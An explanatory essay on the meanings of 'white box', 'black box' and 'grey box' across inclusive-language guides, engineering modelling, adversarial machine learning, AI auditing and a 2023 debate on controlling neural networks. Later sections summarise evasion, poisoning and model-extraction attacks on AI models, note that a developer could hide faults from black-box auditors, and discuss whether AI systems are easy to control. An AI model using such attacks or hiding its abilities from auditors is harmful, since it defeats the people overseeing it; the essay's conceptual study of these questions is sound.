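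The Inclusive Naming Initiative, a group that reviews computing terms, considered the same objection and rejected it. Its *Language recommendation lists* put "blackbox" and "whitebox" in Tier 0, which means that anyone may use them without restriction. On "blackbox", the group follows a recommendation from a working group at IBM. It takes "black" to refer to opacity, meaning details that people can't see or aren't concentrating on, and "white" to refer to transparency. Since neither colour stands for good or bad, the group concludes that the terms don't promote racial bias.

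A blacklist names the people to keep out and a whitelist names the people to let in, so black is the worse colour. But in software testing neither kind of box is worse, since each kind of test catches errors that the other misses. Programmers even make black boxes on purpose. IEEE describes the closed-box view as a deliberate abstraction that lets a programmer change the inside of one component without breaking the others that use it.

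The Initiative's case is therefore strong for testing but weaker for machine learning, where "black box" is often a criticism. In her paper, Cynthia Rudin urges people to stop relying on such models for important decisions. She objects to their secrecy and complexity, and a reader could agree with her without thinking any worse of the colour black. Some readers may still associate the criticism with the colour, but neither Stanford's entry nor the Initiative's cites any research on whether they do.

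This defence doesn't satisfy a broader rule in Apple's style guide. The guide advises writers not to give colours good or bad values, as in "blacklist" and "white hat hacker", and also to use colours only to describe actual colours, not as metaphors for larger concepts. Apple doesn't mention black boxes or white boxes here. But "white box" is a colour metaphor even if white is neutral, so a strict reader of the rule would avoid it, along with "black box" and "grey box", and accept "clear box" and "glass box".

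Two American universities recommend replacing both "white box" and "black box". UC Irvine's *OIT Language Guide for Inclusive Excellence* (2023), for staff in its Office of Information Technology, recommends "glass box testing" or "clear box testing" in place of "white box", and "functional testing" or "acceptance testing" in place of "black box". The University of Pittsburgh's *Inclusive Tech Language* recommends the same replacements. It gives no reason for either, although it explains some of its other entries. UC Irvine's guide gives only a general reason for the group of terms that includes them, which is that a word's history and the connotations it has picked up both matter.

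"Black box" comes from electronics, and historians' accounts show no sign of a racial origin, so UC Irvine's case would have to depend on later connotations. The university accepts that staff may have to use the wording of an outside standard, and suggests that they add a note explaining why the older term is still there. This could apply to "white box", which appears in the joint vocabulary standard of ISO, IEC and IEEE.

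The replacements for "white box" are easy to adopt because NIST gives both as other names for the same method, but the replacements for "black box" change the meaning. Acceptance testing is the check a customer makes before taking over a finished program, whereas black-box testing applies at every stage, from single units onwards. "Functional testing" usually leaves out qualities such as speed. A black-box tester who timed how long the lender's website takes to return a score would have no suitable name for this test if she followed the two lists.

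In *Graybox*, letthemeatgrass (2021) asked the Initiative's mailing list whether "graybox" was non-inclusive, after an employee had suggested adding it to a company's list of such terms. One reply passed on a proposal from a related discussion to use "behavioral testing" for tests that observe only a program's external behaviour and "opaque" for a system that nobody can observe. The proposal avoids the colour term and also removes an ambiguity, because each use of "black box" gets its own term. For "graybox", someone from Intel suggested "partial-visibility" or "partially-transparent", which are clear enough but clumsy.

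Someone could also object to "clear", "opaque" and "transparent", since they treat knowing as a kind of seeing and some readers are blind. Google reports in its entry for the word "see" that its research found language about sight acceptable to a wide range of readers.

### What the other names suggest

The alternatives to "white box" avoid the faults of "white", but each can give a different wrong impression of a system.

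Of the three names, "clear box" implies the most, because "clear" can mean either see-through or easy to understand. The published points score in the first section is clear in both senses, and so is Harlan Mills's clear box. An open-weight language model is clear only in the sense that people can see the weights. If a company sold such a model as a "clear box", it might honestly mean that customers could see the weights, while customers took it to mean that they could understand the model.

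"Clear" is also a verb. In its word list, Google tells writers to use it for unticking a checkbox, so "clear box" on a screen could look like an instruction. The hyphen in "clear-box testing" prevents this.

"Glass" implies less than "clear" does about whether people understand what they see. A watch with a glass back shows its gears even to people who don't know how a watch works. But glass also keeps people from touching what is behind it, so the name is less apt for an engineer who can change a model's weights than for a borrower who can only read a lender's formula.

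"Glass box" isn't always a synonym for "white box". Internet News reported in *Black Box, White Box or Glass Box Testing* (2012) that IBM was using "Glass Box" for a new way of checking the security of web applications. It combined two methods IBM already used: "black box" analysis, which examines a running application in a browser, and "white box" or static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Many testers would have called the combination "grey box".

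People can reach into an open box as well as look inside, so "open" is the best of the names for a system that its users can change. Its natural partner is "closed", and IEEE's page on the closed box gives "open box" as one of the two names for the opposite. But in software, "open-source" and "open-weight" already use "open" to mean that the public can get the code or the weights. If the lender lets a single auditor read and edit its code under a confidentiality agreement, the box is open only to her, but calling it an "open box" could give the impression that the lender had published the code.

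"Transparent" is as literal as "clear", but it too can suggest more than being able to see inside. The consumer who found SCHUFA's new credit score "not transparent" could read the formula, but wanted to know why the rating had changed. Programmers also use the word for something that users don't notice. If the lender moves its website to a new computer and nobody can tell the difference, the move is "transparent to the user". This meaning is closer to that of "black box", because people can ignore what is inside.

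The table below compares the five names. A "yes" in the last two columns is an advantage only if the system really is easy to understand or possible to change. All entries in those two columns, and those marked † in the others, are the author's judgement.

| Name | Does it pair with "black"? | Does it literally describe seeing in? | Does it suggest comprehension? | Does it suggest that the inside can be changed? |
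|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box | Yes, as the usual opposite | No, white paint is opaque | No, though some definitions include it | No |
| Clear box | Not naturally; it pairs with "opaque" | Yes | Yes, strongly | No |
| Glass box | Not naturally† | Yes | Slightly | No, it suggests looking without touching |
| Open box | Not naturally; it pairs with "closed" | Partly, through the opening† | Slightly | Yes |
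| Transparent box | Not naturally; it pairs with "opaque" | Yes† | Yes, but less strongly than "clear" | No |

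## Why is the same model a white box in one field and a black box in another?

Engineers often use the colour of the box to describe where a model came from. A white box comes from physical laws, a black box from measurements, and a grey box from both. Researchers who study the interpretability of machine-learning models use the same colours to describe how easily a person can understand a model. A simple formula fitted to data can therefore be a black box to an engineer and a white box to an interpretability researcher.

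### Colour as a record of origin

The engineers' usage is common in system identification. Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* describes this field as the art and science of building mathematical models of dynamic systems from observed inputs and outputs. In a dynamic system, the future depends on the past. The temperature of a room, for example, depends on how long the heating has been on.

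*Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) defines white-box, black-box and grey-box models. Engineers construct a white-box model from first principles, such as Newton's laws, and from knowledge of the system's internals. For a black-box model, they choose a general structure that can represent the relation between input and output, without regard to the internals. A grey-box model has some components of each kind. The paper's definition of a white box is close to Norbert Wiener's, except that the knowledge usually comes from science rather than from having built the system.

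Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025), in *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, explain the colours by dividing the making of a model into two steps, which they take from Ljung. In the modelling step, an engineer chooses a model class, which is a general form with some numbers left open. In the fitting step, a computer chooses those numbers to match the data. Leaving out time, the two steps are:

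*z* = *M*(*x*, *θ*)

choose *θ* to minimise the total of *L*(*y*, *z*) over all the measurements

*M* is the model class, *x* is the input, *θ* stands for the parameters (the numbers left open), and *z* is the model's output. *L* measures how far *z* is from the measured value *y*, for instance as the squared difference.

Most of the knowledge in a white-box model comes from the modelling step, because a physical law determines *M*. In a black-box model, *M* is a general-purpose form such as a neural network. It can approximate so many relations that choosing it adds almost no knowledge of the system, so nearly everything the model captures comes from fitting.

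### One spring, three models

Hooke's law states that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to its extension:

*F* = *kx*

In the equation *F* = *kx*, *F* is the force in newtons, *x* is the extension in metres, and *k* is the spring's stiffness. Suppose an engineer knows from the spring's dimensions and the properties of its steel that *k* is 50 newtons per metre. Her model is *F* = 50*x*, and she got it without stretching the spring.

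Her colleague knows nothing about springs. He chooses a straight line, *F* = *ax* + *b*, because it is a common form to try first. He stretches the spring by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m and measures forces of 5, 10 and 15 N. The force rises by 5 N for every 0.1 m, so *a* is 50, and the line passes through zero, so *b* is 0. His model is also *F* = 50*x*.

An engineer may call her model a white box and his a black box, even though the formula itself doesn't show which of the two people wrote it. An interpretability researcher would call both white boxes, because anyone can read the formula and see that each extra centimetre takes another half newton. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, put linear regression, the method that fits such lines, at the white end of their scale and read its results the same way.

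A third person might know Hooke's law but not the stiffness. She writes *F* = *kx* and fits *k* to the same three measurements, which again gives 50. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, call a physical model with an unknown constant "off-white", and note that other engineers call it grey. Boos and colleagues also use the colour to refer to a model's origin, but they would call this model white, since in their account white-box models normally have parameters to fit.

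The origin matters because the three models behave differently when something goes wrong. In the second row of the table below, a reading of 15 N is misread as 16 N. In the third row, the spring rubs against its casing, which adds 1 N of friction to every measurement. The fitted models minimise the total squared error.

| Measured forces (N) | Hooke's law, known stiffness | Hooke's law, fitted stiffness | Fitted straight line |
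|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15 | 50*x* | 50*x* | 50*x* |
| 5, 10, 16 (one misreading) | 50*x* | 52.1*x* | 55*x* − 0.67 |
| 6, 11, 16 (friction) | 50*x* | 54.3*x* | 50*x* + 1 |

The misreading harms the straight line most, because the line now predicts a force from an unstretched spring, which Hooke's law rules out. But with friction, the straight line is the only model that gets every force right. The model with a fitted stiffness can account for the extra newton only by raising *k*, so it overestimates the spring's stiffness. Schoukens and Ljung warn that faults in the physical model can corrupt the estimates of its constants.

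Ljung describes the trade-off by splitting a model's average squared error into two parts:

*average squared error* = *bias*² + *variance*

Bias is the error that remains because the model class doesn't fit the system, as with the friction. Variance is the error that comes from accidents in the data, such as the misreading. A more flexible class reduces bias but increases variance. Ljung therefore recommends using physical insight to make the class as small as possible, as long as it still contains a good approximation of the system. He says control engineers call this smaller class a grey-box model.

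A model's origin also affects how far an engineer can trust it outside the range of the data. The three measurements don't show what happens at 2 m, but someone who knows about springs will expect a steel spring stretched too far to deform permanently, after which Hooke's law no longer holds. *Very Short Literature Survey From Supervised Learning To Surrogate Modeling* (Brusan, 2012) lists good extrapolation among the strengths of white boxes and "no reliable extrapolation" among the drawbacks of black boxes.

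Engineers may choose a black-box model deliberately, so the term is not an insult in their field. Schoukens and Ljung write that industry much prefers physical models, but that these can be very expensive to build and hard to use in real-time control. A black-box model is quicker to make and simple to run.

### From snow-white to pit-black

Schoukens and Ljung sort models into seven shades by how much prior knowledge they use. The "snow-white" models at the top consist entirely of known physics, and the off-white models below them have unknown constants. The remaining shades, in order, are smoke-grey, steel-grey, slate-grey, black and "pit-black".

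A simple smoke-grey model predicts the temperature of a tank of water from the voltage applied to its immersion heater. A linear model fails if its input is the voltage, because doubling the voltage gives four times the power. It can work if an engineer uses this fact from physics to square the voltage first, then fits the linear model to data.

Even a model with correct physics may leave some of a system's properties unknown. Schoukens and Ljung derive equations for an electric motor from its resistance, friction, inertia and magnetic field. These properties combine into two numbers, so an engineer who measures only the voltage and the motion can't work out each property, such as the friction, even though she knows how the motor works.

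A pit-black model makes its predictions directly from stored data, without a formula that has parameters to fit. A simple kind returns the output of the most similar past case, its "nearest neighbour". For an extension of 0.22 m, it would compare that value with the three spring measurements, find that 0.2 m is the closest, and return 10 N. These steps are easy to follow, and *Towards a potential paradigm shift in health data collection and analysis* (Herzog and Herzog, 2024) lists nearest-neighbour methods among the models that are *not* black boxes, even though they are at the very bottom of the engineers' scale.

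Conversely, a model built from physical equations can be called a white box and still be opaque. In a finite-element model, an engineer divides an object such as a bracket into small pieces, writes physical equations for each piece, and has a computer solve them all together. In the simplest version, every piece is a spring that obeys Hooke's law. Brusan puts finite-element analysis under white boxes, which correctly describes where the model comes from. But with 100,000 pieces, nobody can follow how a load at one end produces a crack at the other.

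Boos and colleagues use several labels for linear regression in a single paper. They first list it among the traditional choices for black-box modelling, later say that people classify it as a white box because it is easy to interpret, and finally recommend a new label. The labels differ because they are reporting a change in usage. They think the meaning of the colours has moved from the source of a model's knowledge towards whether a person can understand its decisions. In their view, the older meaning suits model developers and the newer one suits users.

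The two meanings give the same label in many familiar cases. Under both, a short physical law is a white box and a deep neural network trained only on data is a black box. People who discuss only these cases could easily talk for a long time without noticing that they mean different things.

### A map with two axes

Boos and colleagues try to reconcile the two meanings by placing models on a map. The horizontal axis is complexity, which increases from left to right. The vertical axis runs from models that depend mostly on the modelling step, at the top, to those that depend mostly on fitting, at the bottom. This gives four regions, with an example of each:

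| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly modelling** | White: Hooke's law | "Human-grey": finite-element models |
| **Mostly fitting** | "Data-grey": decision trees | Black: deep neural networks |

A decision tree is a series of questions that lead to an answer. The questions in a lender's tree might be whether an applicant has missed a payment and, if not, whether she has a steady job. A computer can choose the questions using past data, but a person can still read them.

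The map settles the argument about the spring by showing a model's origin on the vertical axis and its simplicity on the horizontal axis, which the words "white" and "black" can't do on their own. The model from Hooke's law belongs in the top left and the fitted line in the bottom left, because they have different origins but are both simple.

The weakness is that Boos and colleagues also say the vertical axis reflects interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's workings. If so, finite-element models, which are higher up than decision trees, should be easier to understand. Yet the paper describes decision trees as being as transparent and explainable as white boxes, and says that human-grey models lose transparency as they become more complex. The horizontal axis is also supposed to show how easily a person can understand a model, so the two axes overlap.

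The map would be more consistent if its vertical axis showed only the source of knowledge. The axis could also be read as showing whether a model's parts have plain meanings. An engineer can say what each number in a finite-element model stands for, such as the thickness of a plate, even if she can't follow the whole calculation, while a neural network's weights usually have no such meaning. But this reading doesn't explain why the decision tree is at the bottom, since the questions in a tree do have plain meanings.

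The same mixture causes trouble when Boos and colleagues describe how to improve a black box. One way is to build physical laws into a neural network, which they say makes it human-grey. That makes sense as a change of origin, though the network may have as many weights as before. Another is explainable AI, a family of methods for making a model's decisions easier to understand, which they say moves the model towards data-grey. But a method that only produces an explanation after training leaves the network exactly as complex as it was, so the network shouldn't move on an axis of complexity.

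They also suggest that linear regression may become more like a black box as the volume of data grows. But a line fitted to a million measurements of the spring would still have only two numbers. Aldeia and de França give a better reason, which is that a linear model can have too many inputs for a person to keep track of.

The new names can also mislead. "Human-grey" presumably means that human knowledge went into the model, but a reader could easily take it to mean that humans can understand it, which is difficult with these models. There is little sign that the names have caught on. A web search finds no other users, but the paper is recent, and checking citation indexes would be a stronger test.

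### Four meanings of "grey box"

"Grey" depends on what black and white mean, so it inherits their ambiguity. People use "grey box" in at least four ways:

- **Physical knowledge plus data.** MathWorks' *Linear Grey-Box Models*, which is documentation for engineering software, recommends grey-box modelling to users who can write down a system's equations but don't know all the constants.
- **A readable model plus an unreadable one.** Yue (2024), in *A Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution*, counts a combination of a neural network and a linear regression as a grey box.
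- **Partial access.** In software testing, a grey-box tester knows something about the inside of a program, perhaps from its design documents, but doesn't have the full picture.
- **Middling comprehensibility.** Aldeia and de França use the term for models between the white and black ends of a scale of interpretability. Herzog and Herzog likewise rate grey boxes between black boxes and the most readable white boxes for transparency.

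Engineers also disagree about how much knowledge the first meaning requires. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) counts any information about the system besides the measured data, but notes that some authors restrict "grey box" to estimating the parameters of an equation derived from first principles. Under the broad definition, it is hard to find a model that isn't grey, because even choosing what to measure takes some knowledge of the system. The colleague who knew nothing about springs still chose to measure the extension.

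A model can be grey in one sense and not in the others. Hooke's law with a fitted stiffness is grey by origin, but anyone can inspect and follow it. Yue's combination need not contain any physics, so an engineer might call all of it black. If a lender adds a neural network's correction to a simple points score, an applicant can follow the score but not the correction, so she can't follow the total and may be no better off than with the network alone.

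Symbolic regression shows that a model's origin does not determine how easy it is to understand. In this method a computer searches for a formula that fits the data, choosing both its form and its numbers. Aldeia and de França present it as an alternative to both white-box and black-box models, and test it on data from 100 known physics equations. Given the three spring measurements, such a program could return *F* = 50*x*. An engineer who classifies models by origin would call this a black box, although the same formula follows from physics. If the program instead returned two pages of nested functions, the model would have the same origin, but few people could understand the formula.

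Yue's short discussion contains two of the four meanings. One is a combination of readable and unreadable models. The other comes from a definition it cites, which describes "deep grey-box" models as neural networks joined to a model based on theory. The two meanings overlap because the theory-based part is supposed to be understandable, but they differ because a linear regression is readable even when it isn't based on any theory of the system.

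### Would "clear box" avoid the confusion?

The term "clear box" would avoid part of this confusion, because it describes what people can see or understand now, not where the model came from. Both versions of *F* = 50*x* are clear boxes, regardless of who wrote them or how. The nearest-neighbour model is also a clear box, even though Schoukens and Ljung class it as pit-black.

A finite-element model is hard to classify as a clear box, because an engineer can read every equation in it but can't follow 100,000 of them at once. The term "clear box" avoids the question of whether a model was built from prior knowledge, but "clear" can still mean either open to inspection or easy to understand. Some reference works also list "clear box" as a synonym for "white box" in the engineers' sense, so the term doesn't completely avoid that meaning.

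Engineers who replaced "white box" with "clear box" would lose a short way to describe a model's origin, but they already have other terms for it. Schoukens and Ljung mention "first principles modeling" and "mechanistic modeling" as other names for the snow-white kind, and *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* gives "behavioral" as another name for black-box models. An engineer can then call the fitted line both a behavioral model and a clear box, whereas "a black box that is also a white box" sounds like a mistake.

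## Is a neural network a white box if its weights can be read?

In computer security and auditing, a neural network is a white box to anyone who has its weights, even if nobody can explain its answers, because "white-box" describes what someone can inspect or change. Software testers also use this access meaning. In 2023 several AI researchers argued about whether neural networks are white boxes, partly because some of them meant access and others took the term to imply comprehension.

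### What an attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST publishes a terminology for attacks on AI systems. In the current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For systems that make predictions, they discuss three main kinds of attack:

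- In an *evasion* attack, someone alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, for example by taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.
- In a *poisoning* attack, someone tampers with the training data or with the model itself.
- In a *privacy* attack, someone extracts information that the system should keep secret, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks are named for how much the attacker knows about the system. Slides from a talk by Vassilev list all three under the attacker's knowledge. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, a summary of NIST's taxonomy, describes a range from white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, to black-box attackers, who have only limited access.

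"Knowledge" here means having the facts about a system, such as its weights. An attacker who has every weight of an image classifier is a white-box attacker even if she doesn't understand why it confuses two road signs.

CADE's summary describes one end of the range by knowledge and the other by access. Knowledge and access usually go together, but not always. A former employee may remember exactly how a bank built its model after the bank has cancelled his password. A customer can use the model every day without knowing anything about it. NIST lists the attacker's access and knowledge separately, so its list covers both cases.

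As in software testing, the label describes what someone knows about the model, not the model itself, so the same classifier can face both white-box and black-box attacks. Defenders often assume a white-box attacker as a precaution, whether or not one exists. If a model withstands attackers who know everything about it, the defender has less to fear from a leak of its weights.

An attacker can also move from black-box to white-box access. The outsider in the first section started with only the outputs of a lender's secret points score and recovered every weight by using four made-up applicants. NIST calls this model extraction and lists it among the privacy attacks.

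### What an auditor may inspect

Auditors borrowed the terms from security and software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word |
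| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model, including further training, without being able to copy the weights |
| White-box | Do all of this and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | See information about the model's development and use, such as code, training data and the developer's own test results |

With de facto white-box access, an auditor might run her programs on the developer's computers and get the results back. She can analyse the model almost as freely as if she had a copy, while the developer keeps the weights from leaking. Much of the argument about white-box audits is about the risk of a leak, which has nothing to do with whether anyone understands the model.

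Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds, so an auditor can have the weights without the training data, or the training data without the weights. Casper and colleagues also put source code in this category, although in software testing, reading the source code is what makes a test white-box. The difference makes some sense, because an ordinary program's code determines what it does, whereas much of a neural network's behaviour depends on weights that don't appear in the code.

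*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines white-box access differently, as access to the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. A company that shared its weights and kept its code secret would be giving white-box access by Casper and colleagues' definition but not by this one. A reader told only that an audit was "white-box" therefore can't tell what the auditor saw. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods so that others can interpret the results.

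*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also gives a way to rank kinds of access from weakest to strongest by how close each brings an auditor to being able to reproduce the system from scratch, leaving aside the cost.

White-box access still lets auditors find things they would miss from outside. Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer a dangerous question. With black-box access, an auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, so she doesn't know how the model would behave without the filter. A developer who knows her questions could also correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model without its filter, or train it a little further to see whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show.

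An advantage of black-box tests is that they show how the system behaves in use. An auditor who examines only the weights may overlook a filter that every customer will encounter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' title, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

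According to Casper and colleagues, there were no widely adopted norms for AI audits in January 2024. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models had received only black-box access and limited documentation. Some companies had argued against giving them more access. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

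### Certifying a model that nobody can follow

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), by the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and researchers in Linz, calls even the most complex models white boxes. It argues that the public is wrong to see machine learning as a black box, because a developer can trace every calculation inside a model. The paper also proposes a procedure for independent bodies to certify that machine-learning applications meet set requirements.

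Suppose a lender's neural network estimates that an applicant has a 37% chance of missing a payment. If the developer has kept the applicant's data and the weights, she can run the model again, get 37% again, and look up every number the network computed along the way. Repeating the training exactly would be harder, because she would need the same random starting values and have to allow for rounding errors. Winter and colleagues require the training method to produce models that reliably reach a minimum level of performance, but they don't require exact repetition.

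Winter and colleagues intentionally leave interpretability out of their definitions of "black box" and "white box". They accept that a model may have so many operations that nobody can understand the process as a whole. They agree with members of the public who say that nobody can follow a neural network's decisions, and object only to calling the network a "black box" for that reason.

Whether a network is a black box or a white box also depends on the person. Winter and colleagues write that machine-learning services are black boxes to their users, who typically have no access to the inside. By that standard, the lender's network is a white box to its developer and a black box to the applicant.

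Their strongest claim is that only a white box can be certified, because an inspector would have to try every possible input to be sure how a black box behaves. But an inspector with the weights of a large network can't work out its response to every input either. In both cases she has to rely largely on statistics from a sample, and she could check a minimum level of performance from the outputs alone. Drug regulators likewise approve some medicines based on trials, without knowing how the medicines work.

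Access does make certification more reliable. Winter and colleagues warn that a developer may mistakenly report how well a model did on its training examples instead of on new ones. An inspector who can see how the developer trained and tested the model has a much better chance of noticing this mistake. Their argument therefore supports giving inspectors access, though "impossible" is too strong. Their proposed procedure covers only low-risk uses of models that learn from examples with known answers.

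### Improving a model without understanding it

"White-box" has a related meaning in optimisation, the search for settings that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. Training a neural network is a form of optimisation that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are.

Take a model with only one weight, *θ*, and this loss:

*L*(*θ*) = (*θ* − 3)²

The loss is 9 when *θ* is 0, and falls to 0 when *θ* is 3. A white-box optimiser can use the formula to calculate the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at the current weight:

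*gradient* = 2(*θ* − 3)

At *θ* = 0 the gradient is −6. The minus sign means that the loss falls as *θ* rises, so the optimiser should increase *θ*. In gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, it multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.1:

*new θ* = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

The loss is now 5.76 instead of 9. At 0.6 the gradient is −4.8, so the next step takes *θ* to 1.08. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3.

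A black-box optimiser can set *θ* and see the loss, but not the formula. It can still estimate the slope by trying a value on each side of 0. It finds that *L*(0.1) = 8.41 and *L*(−0.1) = 9.61, and divides the difference by the distance between the two values:

(8.41 − 9.61) / 0.2 = −6

This is the same slope, so the black-box optimiser also moves to 0.6. The estimate is exact here because the loss is a simple square. For most functions it would only be approximate.

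The difference matters more when there are many weights. A black-box optimiser that tests each weight separately needs two trials per weight, so a model with a billion weights would take two billion trials for one step. A white-box optimiser can use backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers to find all billion slopes with about as much computation as running the model a few times. Some black-box methods need fewer trials, such as changing all the weights at random and keeping the changes that help, but each trial gives far less information than backpropagation does.

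Both optimisers do the same arithmetic whether *θ* is the number of points a lender gives for a steady job or a weight with no meaning that anyone can name. A person who understands the formula can do better than both, because she can see that the loss is smallest at 3 without taking any steps, but nobody can find the best weights for a large neural network this way.

This use of "black-box" differs slightly from the auditors'. A black-box optimiser can change the weights, whereas an auditor with black-box access can change only the model's inputs. In optimisation, the weights are like knobs on the outside of the box, and the box hides how they affect the result.

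### The argument of 2023

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, called neural networks white boxes "in the sense that we have full read-write access to their internals". Belrose contrasted them with human and animal brains. Scientists can't see which neurons are firing across a whole brain, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of a human brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore can't run gradient descent on a child, so they depend on role models, rewards and punishments.

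Belrose also wrote that people can analyse and manipulate computer programs, including neural networks, "however we want at essentially no cost". Commenters objected most to the claim that analysis has "essentially no cost". One compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and pointed out that researchers spend months trying to explain small parts of a model. She replied that running a gradient-based optimiser costs almost nothing, and that she considered this more important than interpretability.

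The critic then asked how a software engineer would describe a terabyte of compiled program, which is machine instructions without the human-readable source code. The engineer could inspect every bit and run the program one step at a time, but the critic expected most engineers to call it closer to a black box. Belrose thought it was still a white box in a minimal sense. But she saw an important difference from neural networks, because gradient descent can adapt a network's weights to a new task, while changing what a compiled program does takes a lot of work.

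The critic thought that being easy to change had almost nothing to do with being a white box. A black box can have many knobs on the outside. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but most people could understand after a short explanation how its strip of two metals bends as it warms up and works a switch. These examples show that being able to control a system is different from understanding it. They don't show that Belrose was wrong about optimisation, where what matters is being able to change the weights.

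Later that year Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the white-box claim in an essay, "AI is easy to control". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded after skimming it. He thought that having the weights was a reason for hope, but that there was a huge gap between having them and understanding what was going on inside, and that research on understanding them was slow. Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the claim, which was that white-box optimisation gives better control over a system than black-box optimisation, even to someone who has no idea how the system works.

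A passage in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* supports Pope's account. Belrose describes the brain's reward system as a crude form of white-box control because it directly changes the brain's circuits. In her usage, a child's brain is a white box to its reward system even though it is a black box to the parents. A reward system doesn't understand the brain, so she can't have meant that a white box requires understanding.

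But the essay also makes the misunderstanding easy. "Analyse" suggests finding out how something works, and many readers would have known "white box" as a name for models that people can understand. Belrose also writes that all of an AI's thoughts are "transparent" to gradient descent. She means that the algorithm uses the network's internal calculations when it adjusts the weights, not that a person can read those calculations. She defined "white box" when she first used it, but readers evidently still thought of the other meaning.

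### The proposal to drop both terms

Like the commenters, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tired of the argument. He had argued with Belrose about the terms a couple of months earlier, and another participant, Charles Foster, had then persuaded Byrnes that different fields use them differently. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) asked everyone to "taboo" both "black box" and "white box", as in the board game where players describe something without using the obvious words.

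In place of the terms, Byrnes offered two statements that he hoped everyone could accept:

- If a language model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, it might take decades of work to explain in a satisfying, intuitive way why it doesn't answer "banana". If an aeroplane tends to pitch to the left in thin air, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly.
- Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and can run gradient descent on the weights. Nobody can do this with even a mouse's brain.

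The first statement is about comprehension and the second is about access, so both can be true. Someone who accepts both doesn't have to choose between calling the network a black box and calling it a white box. Byrnes also didn't think either statement was enough by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

In a comment elsewhere, Byrnes explained that people were reluctant to give up the terms because each side wanted the words' connotations to help its case. "White box" sounds reassuring and "black box" sounds worrying, even to a reader who has just seen a neutral definition. This is a better reason to avoid the terms than ambiguity alone, which a writer can fix with a definition.

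Others quibbled over the word "taboo". One found it misleading, and another suggested "deprecate", the programmers' word for telling people to stop using an old feature. A third explained that "taboo" meant only avoiding the words during one conversation. On that reading, Byrnes's proposal doesn't require security researchers to rename white-box attacks.

### What was left to disagree about

Whether neural networks are white boxes was a question about how to use the term, and neither Belrose nor Byrnes needed it once they had clarified their views. Belrose agreed that a complete description of a language model would be too complex for a person to find intuitive, and Byrnes agreed that the model's developers can read and change its weights.

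Whether analysis costs "essentially nothing" depends partly on what "analysis" means. The claim is roughly true if it means calculating a gradient, but false if it means explaining an answer. Belrose's critics were right that most readers would expect an explanation, so defining "white box" doesn't fix the claim.

Byrnes guessed in 2023 that an explanation might take decades. One commenter expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous theory and a set of tools in less than a decade. Even if the commenter was right, Byrnes's distinction would still hold, because researchers would have to work out the explanation after they had the weights.

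Another commenter thought it might be easier to explain the answer "apple" by finding the training examples that made it more likely. If the model had read thousands of similar sentences ending in "apple", they would explain where the answer came from but not the calculation that produces it. Only some people would be satisfied with that, so even the factual question depends partly on what they mean by an explanation.

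The main disagreement that remained was about how far people can control a system by optimising it without understanding it. A model with two weights shows what is at issue (the example is invented):

*output* = *θ*₁*a* + *θ*₂*b*

Suppose that in every training example *a* and *b* are both 1 and the correct output is 3. The loss is then:

*L* = (*θ*₁ + *θ*₂ − 3)²

Gradient descent from *θ*₁ = 0 and *θ*₂ = 0 raises both weights equally until each is 1.5 and the loss is zero. If it starts from *θ*₁ = 3 and *θ*₂ = 0, the loss is already zero, so the weights stay the same. The two models give the same answer on every training example, but on a new case where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the first outputs 1.5 and the second outputs 3.

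The optimiser has full access to both weights, but the loss doesn't distinguish the model the developer wants from the alternatives. A person could see the difference at once by reading the weights, because she understands what each one does, but she probably couldn't if there were a billion. The critics' best argument for comprehension is that it could reveal differences between models that the training data don't test.

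Belrose and Pope could answer that the developer can add the new case to the training data with its correct output, and gradient descent would then find the right weights. Belrose also argued that gradient descent strongly tends to find the simplest solution that performs well, which would make some unwanted solutions unlikely. The example can't show how often this works in large networks. Finding out would take evidence about how they learn, whatever we call them.

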